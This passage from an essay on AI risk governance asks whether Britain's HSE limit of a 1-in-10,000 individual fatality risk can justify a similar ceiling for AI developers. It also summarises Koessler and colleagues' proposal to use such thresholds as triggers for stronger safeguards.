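Someone who proposes a limit of 1 in 10,000 for AI can fairly say that Britain has used it for decades as the most risk one plant may impose on a member of the public, that HSE published its reasons and changed the document after comments and an inquiry, and that AI companies should have to justify asking for a higher limit. They can add that some of the industry's own researchers put the risk above this limit and every stricter one. Both arguments would hold even if every other user of the number had copied it from HSE.

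At most, the precedent supports a ceiling on the risk a single developer poses to the person at greatest risk, and the developer would still have a duty to reduce that risk further. It doesn't show that 1 in 10,000 is low enough, since governments that set limits for housing near plants mostly chose stricter ones. The proposer also can't fairly call the limit an international consensus on how much risk people should bear.

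Any limit beyond that needs its own argument. A limit on the total number of deaths depends on how many people are exposed and what they get in return. A limit on the whole industry depends on how a regulator divides the risk among developers. A limit on extinction depends on the value of future generations and on how small a probability anyone can credibly demonstrate.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that, until estimates of AI risk become more reliable, companies use a risk threshold to help decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, but not as the only basis for the decision. A developer could start with a limit of 1 in 10,000, estimate how likely a model with a certain capability would be to cause deaths, and tighten its safeguards if the estimate was near the limit. If it later found a reason to prefer 1 in a million, it would have to change the trigger but could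 keep the method.
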